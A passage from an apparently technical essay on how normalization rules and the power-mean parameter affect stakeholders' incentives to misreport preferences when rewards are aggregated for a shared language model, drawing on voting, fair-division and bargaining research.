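$$\sum_{\{x,y\}} q_{xy}\,\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr)\bigl(u(x)-u(y)\bigr) = \sum_x r(x)\,c(x), \qquad c(x)=\sum_{y\ne x} q_{xy}\bigl(u(x)-u(y)\bigr).$$

The number $c(x)$ is the value to the stakeholder of giving $x$ one more point. Each rule limits the reports differently:

- Range normalization limits each score separately, so the best report gives 1 to every option with a positive $c(x)$ and 0 to every option with a negative one.
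- Unit-sum normalization limits the total, so the best report puts everything on the option with the largest $c(x)$.
- Variance normalization limits the sum of squares, so the best report is proportional to $c(x)$ itself, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Two extreme cases show how much information matters:

| Rule | Best report if every pair is equally likely to be close | Best report if only A and C can win, for somebody who prefers A |
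|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 for options above one's own average, 0 for the rest | A at 1, C at 0, the rest anywhere |
| Unit-sum | Everything on one's favourite | Everything on A |
| Variance | The truth | A and C at opposite ends, the rest in the middle |

Under range normalization, a stakeholder can expect to gain from lying even if it knows nothing about the others. Stakeholder 2's average raw score is 34, so it would give 1 to C and D and 0 to A, B and E. C would win with 1.1, ahead of A and D with 1.0 each.

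Under variance normalization, a stakeholder who thinks every pair is equally likely to be close does best by reporting honestly. In that case $c(x)$ is proportional to the distance between $u(x)$ and the stakeholder's average score, and normalizing a truthful report gives exactly that shape. This may be related to a result of Cotton-Barratt's. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* says he showed that variance normalization resists strategic distortion in certain circumstances if a utility function doesn't "know" the others, though the post's author admits to not fully understanding the point. The post also says that every non-dictatorial normalization with Pareto-optimal results can be vulnerable to lying.

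The protection is fragile because stakeholders usually know something about which options can win. Suppose stakeholder 1 knows only that D and E have no chance, and considers A, B and C equally likely to be in a close contest. Its best report leaves A, B and C at 10, 9 and 1 and raises D and E from 0 to 6.67, the average of the other three. Its normalized gap between A and C rises from 1.99 to 2.88, and A wins. If a set of language model responses includes gibberish, anybody can guess that the gibberish will lose, so a stakeholder can move its reported reward for the gibberish to the average of the rest without knowing anything about the other stakeholders.

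Expected gain may be the wrong test for an agent who wants to avoid any risk. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, call a manipulation profitable if it helps for some reports by the others, and safe if it never hurts, whatever the others report. They measure a rule's resistance by the smallest number of other agents whose reports an agent must know to find a lie that is both profitable and safe. If no such lie exists even with full knowledge, this measure equals the total number of agents.

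They apply this measure to dividing goods, where maximizing the sum of utilities means giving each good to whoever reports the highest value for it. Without normalization, the degree is 0, because reporting the maximum allowed value for everything can only win an agent more goods, whatever the others report. If each agent's values must have the same total and there are at least three goods, the degree rises to 1. Raising the value of one good now means lowering the value of another, and the others' reports might be such that the liar loses the second good without winning the first. No lie is therefore safe without some knowledge of those reports.

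Knowing one other agent's report can remove the risk of lying. Suppose an agent values three goods at 40, 35 and 25, and knows that another agent has reported 0, 60 and 40. It can't win the second or third good by telling the truth, so it loses nothing by reporting 100, 0 and 0. If a third agent reports 70 for the first good, the lying agent wins that good, which it values at 40 and would have lost by reporting truthfully. The degree describes the manipulator's best case, so knowing one report won't always reveal a safe lie.

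This result also applies to range normalization when the options are ways of dividing the goods and values add up across goods, because the two scales are then the same.

A similar argument applies to choosing one option from a list. Under range normalization with at least two other stakeholders, a stakeholder who doesn't know the others' scores can't lie without risk. The gaps between neighbouring options in its true ranking add up to 1, so a false report must narrow the gap between some pair. The others might put that pair well ahead of everything else, with the option the stakeholder likes less leading by an amount that the true gap would overcome but the false gap wouldn't. With enough other stakeholders, the same is true under variance normalization, because the variance is half the average squared gap. The exception is unit-sum normalization, where a stakeholder whose lowest score is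 positive can safely subtract it from all its scores, which widens every gap in proportion. Subtracting each stakeholder's minimum before dividing by the total, as suggested earlier, prevents this.

Hartman and colleagues also construct a rule for dividing goods that is much harder to manipulate safely. Its divisions always ensure that no agent would envy another's bundle after one good was removed from it. The rule uses the binary digits of the reported values to pick one agent to favour and one to disfavour, so any lie might turn a favoured agent into a disfavoured one. This unpredictability protects the rule, because a liar would have to know all the other reports to rule out that outcome. But the proof requires that the rule neither normalize nor cap the values, and the rule becomes impractical to compute when there are many goods.

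### Exaggeration in elections

The closest real-world equivalent of relative utilitarianism is evaluative voting, also called range voting, in which voters grade every candidate on a fixed scale and the highest total wins. Voters needn't use the whole scale, but one who does has in effect range-normalized their scores. Dhillon and Mertens expected voters to realize that their votes would count most if they gave every candidate either 0 or 1. The rule would then become approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like.

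Nuñez and Laslier confirm this for large elections with strategic voters. They call a ballot extremal if it gives at least two candidates different scores and isn't a mixture of other available ballots. On a scale from 0 to 20, the extremal ballots use only 0 and 20. A voter's expected gain is a weighted sum of the scores, so if a middling ballot is a best choice, the extremal ballots it mixes must be equally good. Two rules with the same extremal ballots, up to scale, are therefore strategically equivalent, meaning their equilibria match and have the same likely winners. Evaluative voting is equivalent to approval voting. Cumulative voting, where voters divide a fixed number of points as under unit-sum normalization, is equivalent to ordinary voting for one candidate.

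Variance normalization avoids this collapse. Reports with the same sum of squares lie on a sphere, and no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it. A liar's best report can therefore have any shape, depending on which contests the liar expects to be close.

Even with range normalization, exaggeration isn't always the best choice in small groups, as Nuñez and Laslier found for voters in *Overstating* (2010), an earlier version of their paper. With few voters, one vote can make up a large part of the total, so the chance of changing the winner is no longer proportional to the reported gap.

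An invented example with three stakeholders shows why. The first values options X, Y and Z at 1, 0.6 and 0, and thinks two situations are equally likely. In one, the other two stakeholders' scores for X, Y and Z total 0, 1.5 and 2, so Y wins only if the first stakeholder gives it more than 0.5. In the other, they total 1, 1.3 and 1, so X wins only if the first stakeholder gives Y less than 0.7. By scoring Y honestly at 0.6, the first stakeholder gets the best attainable result in both situations, for an average value of 0.8. Raising that score to 1 would make Y win both times, for an average of 0.6, and lowering it to 0 would give an average of 0.5. A developer with a handful of stakeholders may be in a position more like this example than a national election.

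Simulations suggest that opportunities for strategic voting are common. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* compares eight voting rules by how often a group of voters could do better by voting dishonestly together, and finds range and approval voting among the four most vulnerable. The simulations measure only opportunities, which people may not take.

*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with real voters at five polling stations during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. Of the 4,319 people invited, 2,340 took part. Each filled in an approval ballot and a ballot with grades from 0 to 2, −1 to 1, or 0 to 20, depending on the town.

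Excluding the few participants whose two ballots contradicted each other, about 53% gave the middle grade on the scale from 0 to 2 to at least one candidate they approved on the other ballot. Voters maximizing their influence as in the large-election model would have had little reason to use the middle grade, so many people apparently don't polarize even when they can.

Scores looked more polarized on the scale from −1 to 1, where about 73% of participants gave the top grade to every candidate they approved. The two scales offer the same three levels and differ only in their labels. Baujard and colleagues think voters saw 1 as the only grade that counted as support, and found it harder to give a negative grade than a zero. The change of labels also moved Marine Le Pen, who had both strong support and strong opposition, from fifth place to eighth. Since the wording of a scale can produce polarized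 scores, a developer can't infer from them that people are lying.

The experiment also gives limited evidence about how people vote when they could gain from exaggerating, because its ballots didn't affect the election. Participants were asked to vote as they would in a real election, rather than to report their true preferences, so nobody can tell honest grades from strategic ones. Baujard and colleagues suggest that strategic behaviour may not be a central problem for this kind of voting, but warn that longer scales could give strategic voters more power over honest ones.

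## How the power-mean parameter changes the gain from misreporting

The lies in the previous section all work when scores are summed. A developer who wants compromise will choose a lower $p$, which gives more influence to stakeholders who score an option low. This can protect an honest stakeholder whom a lie would leave badly off, but it can also reward a liar for pretending to be badly off. The next two examples are invented, use range-normalized scores, and show one effect each.

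### A lie that gains less as p falls

Two parties divide a fixed quantity, such as computing time. Each party's true reward is the square root of its share, so it runs from 0 to 1 with diminishing returns. If both parties report honestly, each gets half at every $p$, for a true reward of 0.71.

Party 1 now reports that its reward equals its share. This report also runs from 0 to 1, so range normalization doesn't change it. If party 1's share is $x$, the rule maximizes the power mean of $x$ and $\sqrt{1-x}$:

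| $p$ | Party 1's share | Party 1's true reward | Party 2's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Minimum | 0.618 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

At $p = 1$, the mean is largest when a slightly larger share $x$ for party 1 would lower party 2's reward by as much as it raises party 1's reported reward. This happens when $1 = 1/(2\sqrt{1-x})$, or $x = 3/4$. At $p = 0$, the product $x\sqrt{1-x}$ is largest at $x = 2/3$. As $p \to -\infty$, the power mean becomes the minimum, which is largest when the two scores are equal, so $x = \sqrt{1-x}$ and $x$ is about 0.618.

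The lie hides party 1's diminishing returns, so party 1 seems less satisfied with half than it is (0.5 instead of 0.71) and more eager for a larger share. But once party 1's share exceeds 0.618, party 2 has the lower score. A lower $p$ then gives more weight to party 2's losses, which limits the gain from lying.

At $p = 1$, party 1 can do better than the straight line. It gets a share of 0.83 by reporting a reward that rises linearly to 1 at that share and then stays flat. At $p = 0$ and at the minimum, no report with constant or diminishing returns beats the straight line. For the minimum, this is because such a report is never below the line as it rises to 1, so it meets $\sqrt{1-x}$ at a share of 0.618 or less. For the product at $p = 0$, it is because the report never grows faster than the line in percentage terms. So if the developer accepts only reports with constant or diminishing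 returns, the best lie still gains less as $p$ falls.

Without that restriction, a low $p$ gives party 2 almost no protection. Party 1 can get 99% at every $p$ by reporting 0 for any share below 99% and 1 for any share of 99% or more. At $p = 1$, for example, that split has a total of 1.1, while giving everything to party 2 has a total of 1.

### A lie that gains more as p falls

Eleven stakeholders choose between A, B and C. Ten of them score the options 0.5, 1 and 0. The eleventh's true scores are 1, 0.8 and 0, so it slightly prefers A. If everyone reports honestly, B wins at every $p$, and the average true reward is 0.98.

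The eleventh stakeholder tries to make A win by reporting a lower score $b$ for B. It already gives A the maximum score of 1. For positive $p$, A wins if

$$10 \times 0.5^p + 1 > 10 + b^p.$$

Even with $b = 0$, this requires $0.5^p$ to be above 0.9, so no report can succeed when $p$ is above about 0.152. At lower values of $p$ the lie works, and it doesn't have to be as large:

| $p$ | Reported score for B must be below |
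|---|---|
| Above 0.152 | No report succeeds |
| 0 | 0.00098 |
| −1 | 0.091 |
| −5 | 0.317 |
| Minimum | 0.5 |

When rewards are aggregated by taking the minimum, the liar only has to report 0.49 instead of 0.8, a difference that a developer could easily mistake for noise. The liar gains 0.2 and the other ten stakeholders lose 0.5 each, so the average true reward falls from 0.98 to 0.55.

When $p$ is positive and scores lie between 0 and 1, each stakeholder's term $v^p$ in the sum also lies between 0 and 1, so a single liar can put A ahead of B by at most 1. At $p = 1$, the other ten stakeholders put B ahead by 5. Their lead shrinks as $p$ falls, and at $p = 0.152$ it reaches 1, the most one liar can offset. When $p$ is negative, $v^p$ grows without limit as the score approaches 0, so a low enough score from one stakeholder can outweigh any number of others.

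Adding honest stakeholders helps less at lower $p$. With 100 of them instead of ten, the lie fails for any $p$ above 0.015, and at $p = -5$ the liar has to score B below 0.20 instead of below 0.317 for the lie to work. When the aggregate is the minimum, the threshold stays at 0.5 however many honest stakeholders there are, because only the lowest score for each option counts.

In both examples, a lower $p$ helps whoever seems worse off under the outcome in dispute. When the parties divide computing time, the honest party seems worse off once the liar's share passes 0.618. In the choice between A and B, the liar seems worse off because it claims to be miserable with B. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes a similar tactic under the egalitarian rule, which maximizes the lowest score. An agent gains by understating the value of the goods it wins and overstating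 the value of the goods it loses.

### Vetoes and floors

A single score of 0 makes an option's power mean zero when $p$ is negative or 0 (the geometric mean). Range normalization gives a 0 to the worst option of every stakeholder who isn't indifferent, so each of them vetoes at least one option even when they report honestly.

A liar can veto every option except its favourite by reporting a reward of 1 for the favourite and 0 for everything else. The favourite then wins unless somebody else has vetoed it, no matter how many honest stakeholders prefer something else.

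In the running example, A wins at $p = 0$ and at the minimum when everyone reports honestly. If stakeholder 2 instead reports 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, C wins. If stakeholder 1 also lies and reports 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, every option has a combined score of zero, so they all tie.

Honest stakeholders can cause the same deadlock. In the earlier voting-cycle example, three stakeholders ranked X, Y and Z so that each option was somebody's worst. Range normalization gives each stakeholder's worst option a 0, so all three options tie at zero for any $p$ at or below 0.

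A common way to avoid the deadlock is to count the vetoes. Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, first maximize the number of people who score above zero, and then maximize the product or the minimum of those people's scores. An option with one veto then beats an option with two. This doesn't stop the liar among the eleven stakeholders, because the liar vetoes B and nobody vetoes A.

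Another remedy is for the developer to set a small positive floor $\delta$ by replacing each normalized score $v$ with $\delta + (1-\delta)v$, so that scores run from $\delta$ to 1. At $p = 1$ and at the minimum, this never changes the winner, because it rescales and shifts everyone's scores equally. At other values of $p$, it limits how much a single low score can count.

In the example with eleven stakeholders, a floor of 0.001 is enough to remove the gain from lying at $p = 0$. The floor has to be at least 0.111 at $p = -1$ and about 0.494 at $p = -5$. A floor of 0.494 compresses everybody's scores into the upper half of the scale. No floor works when the aggregate is the minimum score ($p \to -\infty$).

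A floor also weakens honest vetoes. With a floor of 0.01 at $p = 0$, seven stakeholders who score A, B and C at 0.5, 1 and 0 can outvote one who scores B at the bottom, but six can't. This helps if the low score is a lie. But if B really is intolerable for that person, the floor removes the protection that may have led the developer to choose a low $p$.

### Variance normalization below p = 1

Variance normalization always makes some scores negative, so a developer who wants a $p$ below 1 has to shift the scores up first, and the size of the shift can change the winner.

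One method shifts each stakeholder's scores so that the lowest becomes 0. Suppose two stakeholders score 50 options. After the shift, the first stakeholder's polarized report has 25 options at 2 and 25 at 0. The second stakeholder's flattened report has one option at 10, 48 at 5 and one at 0.

At $p = 1$, the flattened report is more powerful than the polarized one, as in the previous section, but the polarized report is more powerful when the power mean is close to the minimum. The polarized stakeholder's score never exceeds 2, while the other stakeholder's is at least 5 for every option but one. The polarized stakeholder therefore has the lowest score for 49 of the 50 options, so the rule satisfies that stakeholder's wishes first.

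The reversal follows from the earlier result that multiplying a stakeholder's scores by $k$ multiplies its weight by $k^p$. With each minimum shifted to 0, variance normalization differs from range normalization only by a multiplier, which is 2 for the polarized report and 10 for the flattened one. The flattened report's multiplier is 5 times as large, so its weight is multiplied by an extra $5^p$, which is 5 at $p = 1$, 1 at $p = 0$, and 0.2 at $p = -1$. At $p = 0$, variance normalization with this shift always chooses the same option as range normalization.

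A stakeholder who falsely flattens its report to gain influence under a sum would lose influence when $p$ is negative. It would do better to polarize its report, because placing half the options at the top and half at the bottom gives the smallest possible range for a given variance. A stakeholder can still veto any option by reporting it at its minimum, which gives that option a score of 0.

The developer could instead add the same constant to everyone's scores. With 50 options, the lowest possible variance-normalized score is −7, which occurs when a report ranks one option last and ties the other 49 for first. Adding 7 to every score therefore prevents negative scores. The polarized scores become 6 and 8, and the flattened scores become 12, 7 and 2.

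This can change the winner. Suppose the flattened stakeholder's favourite is the polarized stakeholder's worst option, and another option is in the middle for the flattened stakeholder and best for the polarized one. At $p = 0$, the favourite wins with a product of 72 against 56. If the developer had shifted each stakeholder's minimum to 0, the products would have been 0 and 10, and the other option would have won.

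A common constant makes vetoes harder to obtain. A liar can push one option down to 0, but this uses all the variance the normalization allows. If it tries to veto two, each gets a score of about 2.1 while the rest get 7.2. But the constant has to grow with the number of options. A larger constant makes the differences between scores smaller relative to the scores themselves, which brings the rule closer to a plain sum for any fixed $p$. A developer who sets $p = 0$ to protect the worst-off may therefore get much less protection than expected.

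### Published results on dividing a budget

These examples don't prove a general law about how $p$ affects manipulation. The closest published comparison is in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026). In its model, each voter approves some projects, a rule divides a budget among the projects, and a voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to projects they approve. Approvals amount to scores of 0 and 1, so range normalization would leave them unchanged unless a voter approves everything.

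They measure manipulability by the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which any voter can increase their true utility by lying. A ratio of 1 means the rule is strategyproof: nobody can ever gain by misreporting. The results differ sharply between rules:

| Rule | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|
| Sum ($p = 1$) | 1 |
| Any $p$ below 1 | At least 2 |
| Nash product ($p = 0$) | 2 |
| Egalitarian rule (minimum) | Grows in proportion to the number of projects |

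Aziz, Lederer and Vollen show that even a value of $p$ just below 1 is much less safe than the sum. A small case of their proof has six voters and five projects: a library, a park and three schools. Three voters each approve the library and a different pair of schools. The fourth approves the park and all three schools, and the other two approve only the park.

Every project has three approvals, so under a sum all divisions of the budget are equally good. Any $p$ below 1 breaks this tie in favour of equality. The rule then gives half the money to the library and half to the park, and every voter has a utility of 0.5. If the fourth voter hides its approval of the park, the rule treats the library and the three schools alike. The fourth voter then benefits from the park's share and three-quarters of everything else, so its utility is at least 0.75. The exact value is 0.81 at $p = 0.5$, 0.83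 at $p = 0$ and 0.86 under the minimum ($p \to -\infty$). With more schools and voters, the gain approaches a factor of 2 or more at any $p$ below 1.

At $p = 1$, the same lie would leave the fourth voter worse off. If the rule splits the budget evenly between tied projects, the voter gets 0.8 by telling the truth and 0.75 by lying.

### Why the Nash product limits the gain

The proof that nobody can more than double their utility by misreporting under the Nash product has two parts. For the first, suppose there are eleven voters. Divide each voter's utility under any other division of the budget by their utility under the Nash division. Because the Nash division maximizes the product of utilities, these ratios add up to at most 11.

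The other part is that changing one voter's report can reduce the product of the other ten voters' utilities by at most a factor of $e$, about 2.72. The ratios for those ten therefore have a geometric mean of at least $e^{-1/10}$, or 0.905, and their ordinary mean can't be lower than that. They add up to at least 9.05, so the liar's ratio is at most 1.95. This limit rises towards 2 as the number of voters grows.

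This argument also covers graded scores, as long as each voter's utility has constant or diminishing returns. It therefore applies to the division of computing time, where a straight-line report raised party 1's true reward by a factor of only 1.15 at $p = 0$.

With graded scores, the sum no longer has an advantage over the Nash product. Suppose one stakeholder scores A at 1 and C at 0.005, another scores A at 0.01 and C at 1, and both score a third option 0. The sum gives everything to A. If the second stakeholder reports 0 for A, everything goes to C, and that stakeholder's true score rises from 0.01 to 1, a factor of 100. Shrinking the two small scores can make this factor arbitrarily large. The sum is strategyproof with approvals only because nobody can exaggerate a score that is already 0 or 1.

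The limit of 2 requires a rule that can divide a budget or choose a lottery. If the rule must pick a single option, the gain can be much larger, even at $p = 0$. Suppose the eleventh stakeholder in the earlier example truly scored B at 0.01 instead of 0.8. B would still win if everyone reported honestly, and A would still win if that stakeholder falsely scored B at 0, so lying would multiply its reward by 100.

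Allowing lotteries makes this lie much less effective. With the original scores, the liar reports 1, 0, 0 and the rule maximizes the power mean of everyone's expected scores. At $p = 0$, the lottery then gives A a probability of only 18%, and the liar's true expected score rises from 0.80 to 0.84. It rises to 0.87 at $p = -1$ and 0.93 at the minimum.

When the power mean is the minimum, the liar does even better with a different lie, which is to understate the value of what it wins. If it claims that C is its favourite and gives A only 0.51 and B 0, A gets a probability of 99%. The liar seems barely satisfied with A, so the rule gives A as much probability as possible.

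A developer can reduce the gain further by giving up some Nash welfare. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen mention mixing the Nash division with an even split between all projects. With ten projects, one such mix has an incentive ratio of at most 4/3, but only one-eleventh of the budget follows the Nash rule. For dividing goods, *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) proves a more general trade-off. With many agents, a rule that limits gains to a factor of $2^{1-c}$ can't guarantee more than about $2^{-c}$ of the maximum Nash welfare. A strategyproof rule ($c = 1$) can therefore guarantee at most about half of that maximum.

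### Manipulation at the minimum

The egalitarian rule has a larger incentive ratio because a voter can hide their approval of a project that others will fund anyway. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) gives an example with three voters. The first likes projects a and b, the second likes only b, and the third likes only c. If all three report honestly, the egalitarian rule gives half the budget to b and half to c, so the first voter gets 1/2. If the first voter claims to like only a, each project gets a third, so that voter gets 2/3 from a and b together.

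The same lie helps the first voter only when $p$ is negative. At $p = 1$, the voter gets its full utility by reporting honestly, because b has the most support, and lying reduces that utility by a third. At $p = 0$, it gets 2/3 whether or not it lies.

The lie would also fail at the minimum if the first voter lost access to b after claiming to dislike it. *Fair mixing* proves that the egalitarian rule becomes strategyproof when people can't use options they said they disliked. A sports club could enforce this by closing a class to members who said they couldn't attend. The Nash product remains manipulable even then, although its incentive ratio is lower than the egalitarian rule's, so neither rule is less manipulable by every measure. Excluding people from options is hard when all stakeholders share one language model.

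Simulations by Aziz, Lederer and Vollen suggest how much voters could gain in more typical cases. The simulations used approval ballots drawn from three random models, with ten projects and up to 100 voters. With 100 voters, at least one voter could gain by lying in every case under the Nash product and in at least 97% of cases under the egalitarian rule. But the largest gain available to any voter averaged 11–18% under the Nash product, compared with 73–74% under the egalitarian rule. These figures assume that the liar knows everyone else's ballot.

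People with less information may only notice obvious opportunities to lie. Psomas and Verma study the division of indivisible items and call a lie obvious if it improves either the best or the worst outcome an agent could get, across all reports the others might make. With three or more agents, each with values that add up to 1, maximizing the sum with suitable tie-breaking creates no obvious lies. An agent might get nothing whatever it reports, and at best it gets every item except its least favourite, which can also happen if it reports honestly. With two agents, obvious lies exist under the sum as well.

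The Nash product and the egalitarian rule always allow obvious lies. Psomas and Verma illustrate this for the Nash product with three agents and four items. One agent values the items at 3.9, 3, 2 and 0.9. If it reports honestly, it might get only the third item, worth 2. If it reports 2, 2, 1 and 1 instead, it never gets only the third or only the fourth item, so it always gets items worth at least 2.9. An agent can therefore improve its worst case without knowing the other reports.

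Evidence from voting also counts against very low values of $p$ when people lie. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) compares rules that award points according to voters' rankings. Rules designed to maximize the product or the minimum of people's welfare were very vulnerable to a manipulator. The Borda count, which awards evenly spaced points, often did better on those same measures.

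In the example with eleven stakeholders, the lie makes A win if the developer maximizes the minimum, and the lowest true score is 0.5. With a sum, the lie fails and B wins, so the lowest true score is 0.8. The sum does better for the worst-off stakeholder in this case, even though maximizing the minimum is designed to help them.

Developers can't assume that guarantees for these rules hold when stakeholders misreport. Zhong and colleagues' training method can maximize the sum, the product or the minimum, but they assume that nobody gives feedback strategically. They cite later work showing that such methods need not be strategyproof.

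### Payments and fake identities

In at least one setting, payments can make honest reporting the best choice below $p = 1$. Goel and Plaut (2020), in *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing*, consider a single divisible good that buyers value differently. For every $p$ between 0 and 1, they construct a payment rule under which each buyer does best by reporting its true value. A buyer who exaggerates gets more of the good, but pays more for the extra amount than it is worth to that buyer. At $p = 1$, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard auction method, already makes honest reporting the best choice.

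Their approach doesn't extend to negative $p$, where buyers who value the good more can receive less of it. It also relies on money as a common unit, which a developer who normalizes stakeholders' scores usually doesn't have.

Goel and Plaut also study a simpler pricing rule, which isn't strategyproof. Below $p = 1$, it charges more than twice as much for twice the quantity, so a buyer can save money by splitting a purchase between several fake identities. At $p = 1$, the price is proportional to the quantity, so splitting saves nothing.

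Without payments, the pattern is different. Under a sum, a stakeholder who enters the same report twice doubles its weight. Under the egalitarian rule, which maximizes the minimum, *Fair mixing* points out that a second voter with identical preferences changes nothing. Copies of an existing stakeholder therefore pose little risk to a developer who uses this rule. But someone who adds one fake stakeholder with a new set of scores can veto every option except the one they want.

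## What happens when every stakeholder misreports

In the examples so far, one stakeholder lied at a time and everybody else told the truth. A stakeholder who knows the rule should expect the others to know it too, so its best report depends on their lies. Economists study this situation with the Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which nobody can gain by changing their own report alone. (The name honours the same John Nash as the Nash product, but the two ideas are separate.)

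### Dividing one good

This example again divides computing time, but party 1's true reward now equals its share, while party 2's is still the square root of its share. Each party may submit any report with constant or diminishing returns. The last two columns show what each rule is meant to maximize, calculated from the true rewards.

| Rule | Party 1's share, both honest | Party 1's share, both misreport | Rule's own measure, both honest | Rule's own measure, both misreport |
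|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ($p = 1$) | 0.750 | 0.500 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| Product ($p = 0$) | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.354 |
| Minimum | 0.618 | 0.500 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The choice of $p$ changes party 1's share by 13 percentage points when both parties report honestly, but has no effect when both misreport. This is because each party can submit a report that guarantees it a half share of the time, whatever the other submits.

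At $p = 0$ and below, that report is a straight line from 0 to 1. The reason is easiest to see at the minimum. A report with diminishing returns never falls below the straight line, so if the other party held more than half the time, its reported reward would be above 0.5 and the straight-line reporter's would be below 0.5. The rule would then move time to the straight-line reporter. Since each party can secure at least half the time this way, every equilibrium splits the time equally.

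At $p = 1$, two straight-line reports add up to $x + (1-x) = 1$ for every split, so all splits tie. Party 1 can break the tie by reporting a reward that rises to 1 at a share of 0.9 and then stays flat, which wins it 90% of the time. The report that guarantees half reaches 1 at a share of one half and then stays flat. If both parties submit it, the sum is 2 at the equal split and lower everywhere else. This kind of report works for any $p$ between 0 and 1. (If reports had to keep rising, however slightly, the split would be only approximately equal when $p$ is above 0.)

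The value of $p$ still affects how much a party needs to know about the other's report. Under the Nash product, the straight line is the best report whatever the other party submits. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, traces this result to Kannai and to Crawford and Varian. Under a sum, the best report levels off at a share that depends on what the other party reports. That share is 0.83 if the other party honestly reports a square root, and just below 1 if it reports a straight line.

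### Several goods

With several goods, the counterpart of the equal split is an equal-income competitive allocation. This is the outcome of a market in which every party has the same budget and buys the bundle it likes best, at prices that make total purchases equal the supply. In the constrained version, no party may plan to buy more of a good than exists.

Suppose two parties divide computing time and the working hours of expert labellers. Party 1 would get a reward of 0.8 from all of the computing time and 0.2 from all of the labelling. Party 2 would get 0.4 and 0.6. A party that receives only a fraction of a good gets that fraction of the reward. If each good costs 0.5 and each party has 0.5 to spend, party 1 buys all the computing time and party 2 buys all the labelling. Their true rewards are then 0.8 and 0.6.

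Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that two parties can arrive at such allocations by lying. In his game, each party submits an increasing reward function with constant or diminishing returns, together with a proposal for breaking ties, and a bargaining rule then divides the goods. He showed that every constrained equal-income competitive allocation for the true preferences is a Nash equilibrium outcome, for a class of rules that includes two familiar ones:

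- Nash's bargaining rule, with getting nothing as the fallback, maximizes the product of the range-normalized rewards ($p = 0$).
- The Raiffa–Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. With two parties and reports of this kind, this maximizes the minimum of the range-normalized rewards.

Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, proved the same result for any number of parties under relative utilitarianism ($p = 1$). The working paper of the same title (Sobel, 1998) also mentions conditions under which these are the only equilibrium outcomes when no party randomizes its reports.

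The equilibrium reports in the two-party theorem are the market prices. In the example, both parties claim to value the two goods equally, at 0.5 each. Neither can do better, partly because both bargaining rules always give each party at least half of the reward it reported for having everything. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) credits Sobel with first applying this property to the problem. To see why it holds under the Nash product, suppose a party's normalized reward is $v$, below one half. Moving the division a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards giving that party everything raises its reward by a fraction $\varepsilon(1-v)/v$ and lowers the other's by a fraction $\varepsilon$. Since $(1-v)/v$ is more than 1, the product rises, so the rule would not have chosen the original division.

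Therefore, if party 2 reports the market prices, it gets goods worth at least half of the total at those prices. The goods left for party 1 cost at most 0.5, which is its budget. Whatever party 1 reports, it gets a bundle it could have bought in the market, and it already has its favourite of those bundles.

Under relative utilitarianism, the straight-line report doesn't give this protection, but a report that levels off does. Suppose party 2 reports twice the market value of its goods, up to a maximum of 1. If party 1 held goods worth more than half the total, moving 1% of them to party 2 would lower party 1's reported reward by at most 0.01 and raise party 2's by more than 0.01. The sum would rise, so party 1 again can't exceed its budget.

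Kıbrıs's version covers more rules and any number of parties. Each party starts with some goods, and the rule can be any that chooses an efficient division according to the reported rewards and leaves no party worse off, by its own report, than it was with its starting goods. Under every such rule, the competitive allocations from those starting goods are equilibrium outcomes. A party that starts with more ends with more. So when a developer divides a resource among people who lie, what each person is guaranteed may matter more than $p$. Lahiri (1989), in *Coalitional Fairness and Distortion of Utilities*, finds the equal-income outcomes under another class of rules, based on fairness between coalitions.

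In the example with two goods, the choice of $p$ matters if both parties report honestly. The sum and the product give all the computing time to party 1, while the minimum moves a sixth of it to party 2, which gives both a reward of 0.67. When both misreport, the equilibrium with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 exists under all three rules, so somebody who chose the minimum to help party 2 may get the same result as somebody who chose the sum.

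The theorems show only that three values of $p$ share some equilibrium outcomes, not that they share all of them. Gómez notes that Sobel gave an example of other equilibria in which the reports aren't straight lines. Kıbrıs shows that straight-line equilibria always lead to competitive allocations when there are two parties, or when there are more and all of them strictly prefer having some of every good. Kıbrıs also suggests that a planner could guarantee a competitive allocation by accepting only straight-line reports.

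The outcome also depends on the tie-breaking proposals. When both parties claim to value the goods equally, their reports no longer show who prefers which good. If the developer ignored the proposals and gave each party half of everything, both would have a true reward of only 0.5. Asking for preferences and computing the competitive allocation directly can also be gamed. In *The Walrasian rule is OM*, Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2025) prove that with linear preferences, anybody who wants some of every good has an obvious manipulation under this rule, meaning a lie that improves the liar's best or worst possible outcome (Troyan and Morrill, 2020).

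### One model for everybody

I would be cautious about applying Sobel's results to a single language model. The most basic difference is that stakeholders share the model instead of dividing it. Party 1 can't take the computing time and leave the labelling to party 2, because both get the same responses.

Kıbrıs studies a partly shared case, where people decide how much of a public good to produce and who pays for it. The counterpart of a competitive allocation is a Lindahl allocation, in which each person faces a personal price for the public good and everybody wants the same amount at those prices. Lindahl allocations are again equilibrium outcomes. But there are also straight-line equilibria that waste resources by everybody's true preferences, even with two people, unless both strictly prefer having some of each good to lacking either one. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*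 (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) comes closer to a shared model by constructing an equal-income market of this kind for any choice from a list of options. This gives a natural candidate for where mutual misreporting might lead, but the paper takes people's utility functions as given, so it doesn't prove anything about misreporting.

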